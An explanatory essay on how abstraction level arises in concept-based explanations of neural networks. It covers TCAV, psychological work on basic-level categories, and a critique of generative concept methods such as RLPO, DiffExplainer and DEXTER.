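# Abstraction level in concept-based explanations of neural networks: how it is set and where it comes from

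## Concepts as explanations, and what abstraction level means

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's decisions in terms of ideas that a person can recognise. For a network that classifies photographs, the explanation might be that stripes push its output towards "zebra", or that red surfaces push it towards "fire engine". The network receives an image as a list of pixel values. Each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces one output for each class. None of these numbers is labelled "stripes". Concept-based methods try to connect them to human vocabulary, often after training and without changing the network.

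The more familiar kind of explanation is the saliency map, a heat map over pixels. To make one, software typically computes how strongly the output for a class would respond to a small change in each pixel, then colours the pixels accordingly. The map shows where in one picture the network is sensitive, but not what matters about that place. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* when they applied Grad-CAM, a popular way of drawing such maps, to a network that recognises actions in video. For the class "playing tennis", one map highlighted the area around the moving rackets, while another highlighted the court but not the players. The second map doesn't show whether the network was responding to the court's colour, its white lines or its shape.

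A map also covers only one picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of two cat photographs, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. To judge how much ears matter to the class "cat", someone would have to look through many maps and form an impression.

Kim and colleagues also tested what people learn from heat maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption at the bottom naming the class. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, which showed roughly whether each network depended on the picture or the caption. This should be an easy case for a heat map, since the caption occupies a separate strip of the image. Yet 50 people who looked at the maps picked the more important of the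 two only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they felt very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), people really want to know whether "human", "glass" or "paper" mattered to the decision, and which mattered more. These questions are about ideas, which don't correspond to single pixels.

### TCAV, step by step

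Kim and colleagues proposed TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) for such questions. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's zebra class. She gathers concept images, which all show stripes (on shirts or awnings, for example), and random images, which have nothing in particular in common. The sets can be small; for one test, on the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.

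She then picks one layer of the network and records its activations for both sets of images. Each image gives a list of *m* activations, which is a point in *m*-dimensional space. If the layer carries information about stripes, the points from the striped images should lie mostly to one side. She trains a linear classifier to find the flat boundary that best divides the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side. It is roughly the direction in which the layer's activations move as an image becomes more stripy.

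Only now do the zebras come in. For each zebra photograph *x*, the analyst works out whether the zebra output would rise or fall if the activations moved a tiny step along the CAV. The quantity she needs is a directional derivative:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here *f(x)* is the list of activations for the photograph at the chosen layer, and *h* is the network from that layer up to the zebra output. ∇*h* is the gradient of that output with respect to the activations, and *v* is the CAV, scaled to length 1. For example, a layer with two activations might have a CAV of (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient at one zebra photograph is (2, −1), then *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more stripiness raises the zebra output. If the gradient at another photograph is (1, −2), then *S* = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so more stripiness lowers it.

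The TCAV score is the share of class images for which the derivative is positive. With *X* for the set of zebra photographs:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

If 35 of 50 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the score is 35/50 = 0.70. The score counts how many derivatives are positive but ignores their size, so 35 barely positive derivatives give the same 0.70 as 35 very large ones. A score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that stripes account for 70% of the decision. Kim and colleagues point out that one could use a measure that takes size into account.

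A TCAV score also applies only to the layer where it was computed, so it is incomplete unless the layer is reported with it. Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, computed scores for the original TCAV image sets on GoogleNet, a widely used image classifier. The score for stripes rose from 0.67 at an earlier layer to 1.00 at a later one, while the score for dots fell from 0.33 to 0.00.

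There is one more step, because the procedure always produces a CAV. Two heaps of unrelated photographs will still have some boundary between them, and that boundary has a perpendicular like any other. So Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random images each time, and keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The precaution earned its keep: at one layer of GoogleNet "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test threw it out. (TCAV has other weaknesses, which bear on what one can conclude from generated images.)

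In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely followed the approximate ground truth. The method also gave sensible results on ordinary classes, with red important for fire engines and arms for dumbbells. The dumbbell result matches earlier work in which images optimised to excite a "dumbbell" neuron also showed an arm.

### Where the concept images come from

TCAV defines a concept only by the images that stand for it. If every picture in the "stripes" folder happens to show a tiger, the CAV will at least partly represent tigers, whatever the folder is called. The concept therefore depends heavily on who or what supplies the pictures.

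In the original method, people collect the examples of a concept. They have great freedom, since the concept need not be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data, though somebody has to think of it first. Stripes are an easy choice for zebras, but the choice is much less obvious for a class one knows little about, and a network may well depend on something that no analyst would guess.

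Other methods extract the concepts from the class images. ACE, an early method, cuts photographs of the class into segments at several resolutions, groups the segments that look alike, and computes a TCAV score for each group. Saha and colleagues did something similar for video, using an object detector to crop rackets, balls and players out of tennis clips. They checked the crops by hand because the detector made mistakes. With extraction, nobody has to guess the concepts, but the method can only return pieces of the pictures. Taparia and colleagues complain that for a zebra it tends to return a patch of zebra rather than stripes as such.

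The newest source is a generator, usually a text-to-image diffusion model. Engineers add random noise to captioned pictures and train the model to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts, using a text prompt to guide each step towards a matching picture.

Taparia and colleagues use one of these, Stable Diffusion 1.5, in their method RLPO, which repeatedly adjusts the generator so that its pictures get higher TCAV scores from the network under test. They argue, with a theorem, that generation reaches at least as many of the network's concepts as collection or extraction does. The theorem adds little support because it assumes that a generator can produce every concept that people could collect or a program could extract, and the conclusion follows immediately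 from that. They are more cautious when discussing limitations, acknowledging that the generator's training data can introduce biases and that its ability to render a given concept varies.

### Three meanings of "more abstract"

Researchers often call one concept more abstract than another, or say that concepts are at different levels of abstraction, but they don't all mean the same thing by these terms.

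One meaning of abstraction level, from psychology, is generality. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, define it for taxonomies, systems in which each category sits wholly inside a larger one. The more a category includes, the higher its level of abstraction, so "animal" is above "big cat", which is above "tiger". "Striped thing" does not fit neatly into a taxonomy because it cuts across categories such as tigers, zebras and shirts. But one can still apply the idea by asking how many kinds of thing a concept fits, and by that measure "striped" is very general.

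In a different sense, abstraction increases from texture to part to object. Kim and colleagues use this sense when they examine which layers of a network let the linear classifier detect a concept. Its accuracy was high at every layer for colours, but rose in the higher layers for objects, which they count among the "more abstract" concepts. They took this as agreeing with earlier findings that lower layers detect features such as edges and higher layers combine them. Elsewhere they call "CEO" a more abstract concept than stripes. That may be true in some sense, but not in the sense of Rosch and colleagues, because there are far more striped things than CEOs.

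Abstraction level can also mean how far a concept is from the class. Taparia and colleagues say that a patch of zebra is less useful as an abstract concept than stripes, by which they mean that the patch looks too much like the zebra photographs it is meant to explain. They measured how similar concept images are to class images and found that their generated concepts were much less similar than the extracted ones.

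For the class zebra, a set of pictures of striped cloth represents a more abstract concept than a set of pictures of horses if abstraction means generality or distance from the class. Far more kinds of thing are striped than are horses, and striped cloth looks less like a zebra photograph because it has no legs, mane or grass. If abstraction instead means position on the order from texture to object, the horse is more abstract, because stripes are a texture, at the bottom of that order, and a horse is a whole object.

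Generality also differs from distance from the class, and confusing these two does the most damage. Taparia and colleagues show a run for the class tiger that starts from the word "zoo". The pictures become more animal-like, then gain stripes, then take on a tiger's colours, and end up as tigers. The concept becomes more specific as the pictures become more like the class, but one does not measure the other. GoogleNet classified the first picture as an oxcart, which looks very little like a tiger but is not a more general idea than a tiger. Only the TCAV score stops a method from scoring well on distance from the class by producing any irrelevant picture, and the TCAV score is unrelated to generality.

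The term "abstraction level" is best reserved for generality. The more kinds of thing a concept fits, the higher its level. Similarity measures capture how closely a concept resembles the class, which may correlate with abstraction level in one run but not in another.

### Why people prefer a middle level

People tend to categorise things at a middle level of generality. Asked what they are sitting on, most will say "a chair" rather than "a piece of furniture" or "a kitchen chair". The most specific concept may therefore not make the best explanation.

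Rosch and colleagues called this middle level the basic level and spent much of their paper trying to pin down what is special about it. In one experiment, they gave students the names of objects at three levels and asked them to list all the attributes they could think of, with 20 students per name. An attribute counted if at least six students listed it. "Furniture" had three such attributes. Chair, table and lamp averaged 9.0, and more specific names such as "kitchen chair" and "floor lamp" averaged 10.3. So moving down from furniture to chair adds a lot of information, and moving down again adds very little. The other man-made categories, such as tools and vehicles, showed the same broad pattern.

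Their explanation balances two considerations. A category is useful if knowing that something belongs to it lets one predict many of its properties, which favours narrow categories. But each extra distinction takes effort and is pointless if it makes no difference to the task at hand, which favours broad ones. They express this balance in terms of cue validity, the conditional probability of a category given an attribute. The sum of cue validities over a category's attributes tends to be highest at the middle level. It is low for furniture because pieces of furniture share so few attributes, and low for kitchen chair because nearly everything true of kitchen chairs is also true of other chairs, so each attribute is only weak evidence that something is a kitchen chair.

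Three-year-olds group things by basic category much more reliably than by broader category. Rosch and colleagues showed them three pictures at a time and asked them to pair the two that were the same kind of thing. When the pair came from one basic category (two cats, with a vehicle as the odd one out), the children were right 99% of the time. When the pair shared only a broader category, as a cat and a fish do, they were right 55% of the time, where guessing would be right a third of the time. By the age of four, the gap had nearly closed.

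They also found that the basic level is the most general level at which the members of a category have similar shapes and people can recognise an averaged outline. A drawing of one chair can stand for chairs in general, but a drawing of furniture has to show a particular kind, such as a lamp or a table. Likewise, each picture from an image generator given the prompt "animal" must show a particular kind of animal, or a blend of several, so the general idea can only come from the variety of the whole set. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*. Their network gives explanations at two levels, such as dog and border collie, but they leave out "animal" because the properties that go with it (being alive, breathing) are hard to find in an image.

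The basic level varies between people, however. Based on work by anthropologists, Rosch and colleagues had expected maple, trout and eagle to be basic, but their students' answers put the basic level one step higher, at tree, fish and bird. They wondered whether a fish expert would have answered differently. In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) studied the effect of expertise with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience. Within their own field, the experts listed almost as many new features for a specific kind, such as robin, as for bird. They also used the specific names as often as the basic ones and recognised the specific kinds just as fast. Outside their field, they listed far fewer new features for the specific kinds, much as the students had. The right level for an explanation therefore depends on who reads it, and "bird"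 may be specific enough for some readers but not for others.

So it is natural to want to control the level, but it is unclear whether the generative methods allow this. Taparia and colleagues get concepts at different levels by changing RLPO's stopping threshold η, the TCAV score above which the method does not update the generator. However, they say they cannot currently determine which η would give a particular level, so it may only be possible to observe the level afterwards.

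The abstraction level may come from the network being explained or from the image generator. When pictures that began as a zoo turn into a striped orange animal, the change may reflect how GoogleNet represents tigers, or what Stable Diffusion tends to draw whichever network steers it away from "zoo". In the second case, the sequence from general to specific would be a fact about the generator, and it would be a mistake to read it as an explanation of GoogleNet.

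## How RLPO generates concepts and moves between levels

RLPO (reinforcement learning-based preference optimization) runs three neural networks in a loop. The network under test, such as GoogleNet, stays fixed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images, and a third network selects its next prompt. At each step, GoogleNet provides only two TCAV scores, so any information about GoogleNet in the finished images must come from those scores.

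### Where the seed prompts come from

To get the words the loop starts with, Taparia and colleagues feed patches of the class images to BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. They ask it the same seven questions about every patch, covering the pattern, the colours, the background colour, what is in the background, the primary texture, the secondary texture and the shape of the image. For a patch of tiger, the answers might include "stripes", "orange and black" and "grass".

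A program then cleans up the answers. It drops words like "the", reduces the rest to their dictionary forms and removes near-duplicates. It counts two words as near-duplicates if they are more than 95% similar according to CLIP, a model that turns words and pictures into lists of numbers that software can compare. Finally, it scores how well each remaining word matches each class image, averages the scores for each word and keeps the top 20.

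This stage does not use GoogleNet, so another network tested with the same class images would start from the same 20 seeds for tigers.

The questions and the filter also don't account for how general a seed is, and the seeds vary a lot. One seed for tigers was "orange black and white", which fits many things, and one for basketballs was "basket". One for the lionfish, a striped fish, was "zebra", which is about as specific as "lionfish". RLPO therefore starts from several levels of abstraction.

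The seed word also doesn't reliably describe the resulting concept. GoogleNet's top three concepts for zebras came from the seeds "stripes", "running" and "mud". The "running" pictures showed trees, and a separate model that locates concepts within a photograph matched them to the background behind the zebra. A reader who saw only the seed word could wrongly conclude that GoogleNet responds to movement.

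### One step of the loop

At each step, the third network picks one of the 20 seeds and Stable Diffusion makes ten pictures from it. RLPO splits these at random into two groups of five and computes a TCAV score for each group, as an analyst would for pictures she had collected. For GoogleNet, it computes the scores at inception4e, a fairly late layer.

Both groups come from the same prompt and generator, so they differ only in the random noise each picture started from. Suppose the seed is "stripes", and one group happens to contain more striped fur and less striped cloth. If that group scores 0.58 and the other 0.46, RLPO treats the group with more fur as the preferred one.

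RLPO then compares the higher score with the stopping threshold η, which Taparia and colleagues set to 0.7. If the score is 0.7 or less, RLPO fine-tunes the generator to make pictures more like the preferred group. Otherwise, it leaves the generator unchanged. Taparia and colleagues call pictures below the threshold "proxy states" and pictures that reach it "explainable states".

The threshold is meant to keep the generator from skipping the explainable states and going straight to the class. Without it, a search for images that raise GoogleNet's tiger output would presumably favour pictures of tigers. That explanation would be correct but of little use, because it would not show which features of a tiger GoogleNet responds to.

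When a seed's score crosses the 0.7 threshold, RLPO skips the update at that step but continues the run, and updates resume if the same seed later scores below 0.7. All 20 seeds share one set of generator weights, so an update for "mud" can change what the generator draws for "stripes". The pictures for a seed therefore depend partly on which other seeds came up before it.

### How the generator learns a preference

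Retraining all of Stable Diffusion at each step would be very slow. RLPO instead uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \lambda ab$$

Here *w* stands for the generator's weights at step *t*, λ is a small constant, and *a* and *b* are two matrices whose product has the same shape as the weight matrix it corrects. RLPO uses rank 8, so *a* has 8 columns and *b* has 8 rows. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, the correction takes 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

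RLPO learns the correction using the loss from Diffusion-DPO, a method for training image generators on human choices between pictures, but replaces the human choices with TCAV scores. A diffusion model becomes more likely to generate a picture as it gets better at predicting the noise added to it. The loss compares how much the generator's noise prediction has improved on a picture from the preferred group with how much it has improved on a picture from the other group.

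Let *x*₁ be the preferred picture after the program has added noise ε₁ to it. The change in the generator's error on this picture is

$$d_1 = \|\epsilon_1 - \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{new}}(x_1)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_1 - \hat{\epsilon}_{\text{old}}(x_1)\|^2$$

where the hats mark the noise that the generator predicts after the update (new) and before it (old). If *d*₁ is negative, the generator has improved on the preferred picture. Define *d*₂ in the same way for the other picture. The loss for the pair is then

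$$L = -\log \sigma\big(-k\,(d_1 - d_2)\big)$$

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive factor *k* controls how sharply the loss responds. The full loss is an average over many pairs and amounts of noise.

Before the update, the new and old generators are identical, so *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose *k* is 100 and the update lowers the error on the preferred picture from 0.20 to 0.18 and raises the error on the other from 0.20 to 0.21. Then *d*₁ − *d*₂ = −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03, and the loss drops to −log σ(3), about 0.05.

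The TCAV scores appear nowhere in this formula. They decide which picture counts as preferred and then drop out, so a win by 0.58 to 0.46 has the same effect as a win by 0.58 to 0.57. Each update thus carries a single bit of information from GoogleNet to the generator, namely which group scored higher, and 30 updates carry at most 30 bits. (The scores also influence which seed comes next, and whether there is an update at all.)

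A picture of a tiger contains far more information than that. The fur, the whiskers and the light on the grass must come from what Stable Diffusion can already draw, and GoogleNet's scores can only select among the pictures that Stable Diffusion generates. GoogleNet could still have a large influence on the level, because a few bits can narrow the choice a lot. For example, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one item in a million.

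### How RLPO chooses between seeds

The network that picks the seeds is a deep Q-network, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions pay off. Here an action is the choice of a seed, and the situation in which the network chooses consists of the preferred pictures from the step before. The reward is the higher of the two TCAV scores, multiplied by a scale factor ξ:

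$$r_t = \xi \cdot \max(\text{TCAV}_1, \text{TCAV}_2)$$

The factor ξ starts at 0.1, rises with each update, and jumps to 1 when a score exceeds the threshold of 0.7. A score of 0.50 gives a reward of 0.05 at the start and 0.30 once ξ has reached 0.6. A score of 0.80 is above the threshold, so it gives the full 0.80. Taparia and colleagues reason that the generator keeps improving, so the same seed should receive a larger reward as its images approach the threshold.

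Their descriptions of ξ don't agree, however. The detailed algorithm adds a fixed amount to a single ξ. The main text gives each seed its own ξ and replaces it at every step with (ξ + 1)/*T*, where *T* is the total number of steps. With *T* = 100, that formula lowers ξ from 0.1 to 0.011 and then holds it at about 0.010, so the factor falls when it should rise. The formula, which also appears in the workshop paper by Taparia and colleagues, is probably a misprint for ξ + 1/*T*, which would make the factor rise as described.

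For each seed, the Q-network estimates the total reward that RLPO can expect from picking it now and choosing well afterwards. Later rewards count slightly less, by a factor of 0.99 per step. Training moves the estimate for the chosen seed towards

$$r_t + 0.99 \cdot \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

which is the reward just earned plus the discounted value of the best choice at the next step. A seed with a poor score today can therefore still be worth picking if it tends to lead to better ones. Nothing in the reward refers to abstraction level. Striped cloth with a score of 0.8 earns exactly as much as a tiger with a score of 0.8.

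Taparia and colleagues compared the Q-network with three simpler rules for picking from the list of 20 seed words. Each of these rules picks the best seed so far some of the time and a random seed otherwise. They switched off the updates to the generator and measured how evenly each method spread its choices. Their main measure was entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of choices that went to a given seed. The Q-network reached 2.80, and the simpler rules reached 2.40, 1.95 and 1.85. The Q-network also had the highest ratio of the mean number of choices per seed to the standard deviation, at 2.17, compared with 1.04 for the best of the simpler rules.

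But even use of the seeds is a strange goal for a search. If the logarithm is natural, using all 20 seeds equally often would give an entropy of log 20, or about 3.00. Choosing seeds at random would come very close to that, and so score higher than the Q-network without any learning. The paper also reports average normalised counts from 0.15 to 0.43, but its printed formula would give 1/20 for any selection rule.

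In a more relevant comparison, they fine-tuned the generator on every seed in turn, with the same time budget as RLPO, and the "stripes" pictures came out visibly worse than with the Q-network. This is a judgement by eye about one seed, but their explanation is plausible. Fine-tuning on every seed spends as much time on poor seeds as on promising ones, whereas the Q-network tries many seeds at first and later concentrates on one or two. This concentration is awkward for studying abstraction levels, because some seeds get far more updates than others and their pictures end up much further from where they started.

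### From "zoo" to "tiger"

The main evidence that RLPO moves between levels is the tiger run that starts from "zoo". According to the figure caption, the pictures become more animal-like at step 10, gain stripes at step 20 and take on the tiger's colours at step 30. GoogleNet labels the pictures "oxcart" at first and "tiger" by the end.

The change in the label that GoogleNet gives to the generated pictures is partly independent evidence that the updates brought them closer to what GoogleNet classifies as a tiger, because RLPO never uses that label. It uses only the effect of the CAV on photographs of tigers.

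The order of the features is less certain. In the caption, the stripes come before the colours, but the text starts with a four-legged animal with orange fur, then adds black and white stripes, and finally whiskers. The conference slides by Taparia and colleagues follow the caption.

This discrepancy matters because the RLPO paper reads the sequence as a hint about what GoogleNet prioritises when it identifies a tiger, and the caption and the text give opposite answers on whether that is colour or stripes. The level drops in either version, since "orange animal" and "striped animal" both fit more kinds of thing than "orange striped animal" does.

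The run also provides little evidence about η, because it varies the number of updates rather than η. Showing that η sets the level would require several runs at each of several fixed values of η, with runs at the same value consistently reaching the same level. And almost any gradual path from a zoo scene to a tiger will pass through something that looks like an animal and then something that looks like a striped or orange animal, whatever drives the change.

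Taparia and colleagues have toned down their claim about abstraction levels over time. In an early version of the paper, they listed generating concepts at different levels among their main contributions, as a first for concept-based explanation. In the June 2025 version, they dropped it from that list and put the tiger run in an appendix. They promised "complex and abstract concepts" in the early abstract, but "diverse concepts" in the one published in the conference proceedings. The appendix still includes their admission that "our method currently cannot determine η to achieve a specific abstraction level". The slides still present the levels as an advantage of RLPO, but leave out this admission.

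### What the theorems assume

Besides the tiger run, they offer two theorems in support of the claim that varying η varies the level. Theorem 2 is about the reward. It states that the reward rises as the pictures move from a proxy state towards an explainable one, and that it doesn't rise if they move on from there towards the class. For the proof they write the reward at step *t* as

$$R(t) = K \cdot S_t \cdot f(t)$$

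where *K* is a constant, *S*ₜ is the TCAV score and *f(t)* is the scale factor, which equals ξ*t* up to the threshold and is constant after it. Before the threshold, the change in reward from one step to the next is

$$R(t+1) - R(t) = K\xi\,\big[\,t\,(S_{t+1} - S_t) + S_{t+1}\,\big]$$

This can't be negative if the score never falls, and the proof assumes that the score rises until it reaches the threshold. It is reasonable to expect the score to trend upward, because the updates make high-scoring pictures more likely. But the scores come from five pictures at a time, so assuming a rise at every step is much too strong.

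The reward can rise even when the score falls. For example, if the score drops from 0.50 to 0.48 at *t* = 10, the bracket is 10 × (−0.02) + 0.48 = 0.28, which is positive, so the reward goes up although the pictures have become slightly worse. The increase comes mostly from the growing scale factor, so a rising reward is weak evidence of progress towards a concept that matters to GoogleNet. The RLPO plots of cumulative reward add little evidence, because although the curves climb steadily for every network, a running total of rewards that are never negative cannot fall.

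The proof assumes that consecutive scores are about equal for pictures beyond the threshold. That makes sense while RLPO does not update the generator, but then the pictures aren't moving towards the class. If the updates continued, the score could rise from 0.7 to 1.0, and the reward would rise too.

Theorem 3 states that as the generated concepts get closer to the class, they overlap more with the network's own concepts. In the proof, RLPO keeps the better of two samples at each step, which gradually moves the generated concepts towards the class. The proof assumes that the network's concepts are already close to the class, so moving towards the class also means moving towards the network's concepts.

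This assumption is most of what the theorem was supposed to establish. It also fits poorly with the paper's criticism that extraction methods produce concepts that look too much like the class. If GoogleNet's concepts do lie close to the class, patches of zebra images are a good place to look for them. But if they include general ideas such as stripes, some of them lie far from the class and the assumption fails.

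Neither theorem has a term for generality. Within a single run whose scores rise steadily, a higher η can't make the updates end sooner, so it leaves the pictures where they are or moves them further along the path. If the pictures also become more specific along that path, a higher η gives a concept that is equally specific or more so. A user then knows whether to raise or lower η, but can't tell which level a given setting will produce, and that level would differ from seed to seed.

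### Why one threshold can give several levels

A made-up example shows how two seeds can finish with the same score but at very different levels. Suppose the class is tiger, η is 0.7, and RLPO computes each score from 50 tiger photographs. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the two seeds are separate runs.

| Updates so far | Pictures from "stripes" | Score | Pictures from "zoo" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
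| 0 | striped cloth and awnings | 0.64 | fences, paths, a few animals | 0.40 |
| 3 | orange and black striped surfaces | 0.72 | fences and more animals | 0.42 |
| 10 | no further updates | – | four-legged animals | 0.48 |
| 20 | no further updates | – | striped four-legged animals | 0.60 |
| 30 | no further updates | – | striped orange big cats | 0.72 |

Both seeds finish at 0.72, because in each case the tiger output rises for 36 of the 50 photographs. But "stripes" ends at orange and black stripes, which fit scarves, road barriers, wasps and tigers, while "zoo" ends at "striped orange big cat", which fits only tigers. Lowering η to 0.58 makes both results more general but leaves them at different levels. "Stripes" now passes with no updates and gives striped cloth, while "zoo" stops after 20 updates and gives striped four-legged animals. That concept is still narrower than the orange and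 black stripes that "stripes" gave at the higher threshold.

In real runs, a seed may never reach the threshold. Taparia and colleagues report the important seeds for tigers on GoogleNet as "orange black and white" and "orange and black", both with a score of 0.66, and "blurry image", with 0.62. All three are below the threshold of η = 0.7, so none is an explainable state by their own definition, and the threshold can't have fixed the level of these concepts. Their level presumably depended on how many updates each seed had received by the end of the run.

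Other concepts score well above the threshold, η. In a comparison of RLPO with three extraction methods, all ten concepts scored 1.0, although some looked much more like the class than others. Scores can reach 1.0 even with η set to 0.7 because RLPO only checks whether a score is above η, and one update may raise it from 0.65 to 0.75 or all the way to 1.0.

The score also can't rise above 1.0. Striped cloth and a finished tiger could both reach that maximum, and then no value of η would separate them.

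The layer can also affect how specific a concept becomes. The collected pictures of stripes scored just below 0.7 at one layer of GoogleNet and well above it at a later one. If generated stripes scored similarly, RLPO with η at 0.7 would start adjusting them at the earlier layer but accept them unchanged at the later one. The concept would then be more specific at the earlier layer, even with the same seed, network and threshold.

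Taparia and colleagues found that TCAV's default classifier gave scores that varied a lot from run to run, so they replaced it with logistic regression, another way to fit a linear boundary. This should remove much of the randomness in the fitting, but not the randomness in which five pictures the generator draws. In a layer with many thousands of activations, some linear boundary will almost always separate five pictures from the random pictures, and its direction can depend heavily on which five they are.

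RLPO compares the higher of two scores with the threshold, which makes it even more likely that a seed will cross by chance. Suppose a seed's true score is 0.60, but each measurement from only five pictures is either 0.45 or 0.75, with equal probability. A single group of pictures would exceed the 0.7 threshold half the time. At least one of two groups would exceed it three quarters of the time, and RLPO would then skip an update that the seed should have had. Two runs with identical settings could therefore leave the same seed at different levels. Larger groups would reduce the problem, but every extra picture takes time to generate, and RLPO is already too slow to run in real time.

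### The price of a general concept

In the made-up run from "zoo", a user who wants a general concept might pick the four-legged animals at step 10. To get them from RLPO, she would have to set η just below 0.48. But a direction that has nothing to do with tigers tends to score about 0.5, so she would be accepting a concept that scores no better than a meaningless one. In practice, η therefore has to be between 0.5 and 1.0, and the more general pictures in a run may well come before the score reaches 0.5.

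Those pictures also reflect GoogleNet the least. By step 10 the generator has received at most 10 bits from GoogleNet's scores. At step 0 it has received none, so the first zoo scenes are just what Stable Diffusion generates for "zoo". The later pictures reflect GoogleNet more and score higher, but by then they are starting to show tigers. A user who lowers η to get generality therefore has less evidence that the concept has anything to do with the network.

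She could save the pictures from every step and choose the level she likes afterwards. This is easy and avoids guessing at η, but it limits her to the levels this run passed through, and the early pictures still have low scores.

Most of this does not apply to a seed like "stripes" in the example. Its pictures are general and score well from the start, so they need few updates or none. Stable Diffusion has then drawn them without any influence from GoogleNet, but this doesn't count against the score, since people also collect pictures of stripes without GoogleNet's help. The generality here comes from the word, and RLPO has done little more than illustrate and test it.

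The starting word matters even more in the text version of RLPO. Taparia and colleagues applied it to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using the language model Mistral-7B as the generator. Each word of the input, apart from words like "the", serves as a seed, and Mistral proposes synonyms for it. For "team" it gave "group", "crew", "unit", "squad", "alliance" and "partnership". Some of these are slightly broader or narrower than "team", but a synonym has to stay close in meaning to the original word. The text version therefore has no equivalent of the shift from a zoo to a tiger, and the starting word largely determines the level of abstraction.

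## How prompts and vocabularies set the level of generated concepts

RLPO trains the generator to produce different images for the same word, so "zoo" eventually produces tigers. Other methods keep the generator's weights fixed and search for the prompt whose images most strongly activate the network under test. With these methods, "zoo" always produces zoo scenes, so the abstraction level can change only if the prompt does.

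### Searching for a vector

Stable Diffusion looks up each word of a prompt in a table, which holds a list of numbers, or vector, for every entry in its vocabulary. A text encoder then combines these vectors into the signal that guides the drawing. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, skip the table and adjust a vector directly, whether or not it matches any word. For a class *c*, their method DiffExplainer looks for the vector *t* that minimises

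$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log p_c(G(z,t))\big]$$

Here *G(z,t)* is the picture the generator makes from starting noise *z* and vector *t*, *p_c* is the probability the network under test assigns to the class, and 𝔼 is the average over starting noises. The method draws new noise at every step because a vector fitted to one noise sample might work only for that picture.

To decide how to change *t*, the software traces the gradient from the class output back through the network and then every denoising step. An ordinary diffusion model can take hundreds of steps, so Pennisi and colleagues use a faster version that takes fewer than ten. The gradient gives a direction of change for every number in the vector, far more information than the single bit RLPO gets from each comparison.

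The generated pictures often leave out the object that the class names. For CaffeNet, an older image classifier, the pictures for "bee" showed flowers without bees, and those for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees but no sled. Pennisi and colleagues interpret these omissions as biases of the network. An earlier method, whose generator could draw only the kinds of picture it was trained on, kept producing bees for the same network.

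Flowers and bees tend to appear in the same photographs, but a flower is not clearly a more general concept than a bee. DiffExplainer's objective has no term for generality, so its search can end at any level of abstraction.

A user can set part of the prompt by hand. When Pennisi and colleagues put "A texture of" or "A shape of" in front of the learned vector, they got textures or shapes for the same class. The network, the generator and the objective stayed the same, so the change in wording is the likely cause, though they show this only with example pictures. The wording controls where a concept falls between texture and object, but not how general it is. Fur and tiger fur are both textures, but tiger fur is more specific.

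A free vector is also unreadable, so the user has to judge the level from the pictures. Pennisi and colleagues also tried a version restricted to the vocabulary. For "bee" on Robust ResNet-50, a classifier hardened against small deliberate changes to its input, this version produced "a picture of flower cluster".

### Searching for words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method built around real words. It starts from a sentence with a blank, "a picture of a …", and fills the blank using BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words. On its own, BERT would fill in whatever usually follows "a picture of a", so DEXTER puts a vector, called the soft prompt, in front of the sentence and trains only that vector.

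At each step, BERT scores each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest, while still letting gradients through. A table then converts the chosen word to the matching entry in the vocabulary of CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion uses. A word with no match becomes a string of zeros, which makes the prompt meaningless, so training steers BERT away from such words. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the prompt, and the network under test processes it.

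For a target neuron with activation *n*, the activation loss is

$$\ell(n) = \begin{cases} -n & \text{for a hidden neuron} \\ -\log n & \text{for a class output} \end{cases}$$

When there are several target neurons, DEXTER adds up their losses. For a class output, *n* is a probability, so raising it from 0.05 to 0.60 lowers the loss from 3.00 to 0.51.

In early experiments, this loss alone gave slow progress or none. The gradient has to travel back through the network, the generator and BERT, and very little of it reaches the soft prompt. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a shorter route. For each blank *i*, DEXTER stores the best word found so far, the pseudo-label *yᵢ*, and trains the soft prompt to make BERT predict it again. The full loss is

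$$L = \sum_k \ell(n_k) - \sum_i \log s_i(y_i)$$

where *sᵢ(yᵢ)* is the probability that BERT gives to the pseudo-label at that blank.

DEXTER averages the activation loss over all the times a word has come up and compares the result with the record, so one image with a low loss may not be enough to replace a pseudo-label. Suppose that "snow" holds the record for "dog sled" with a loss of 1.3. If "dog" comes up once with a loss of 3.0 and again with 0.4, its average is 1.7, so "snow" remains the pseudo-label.

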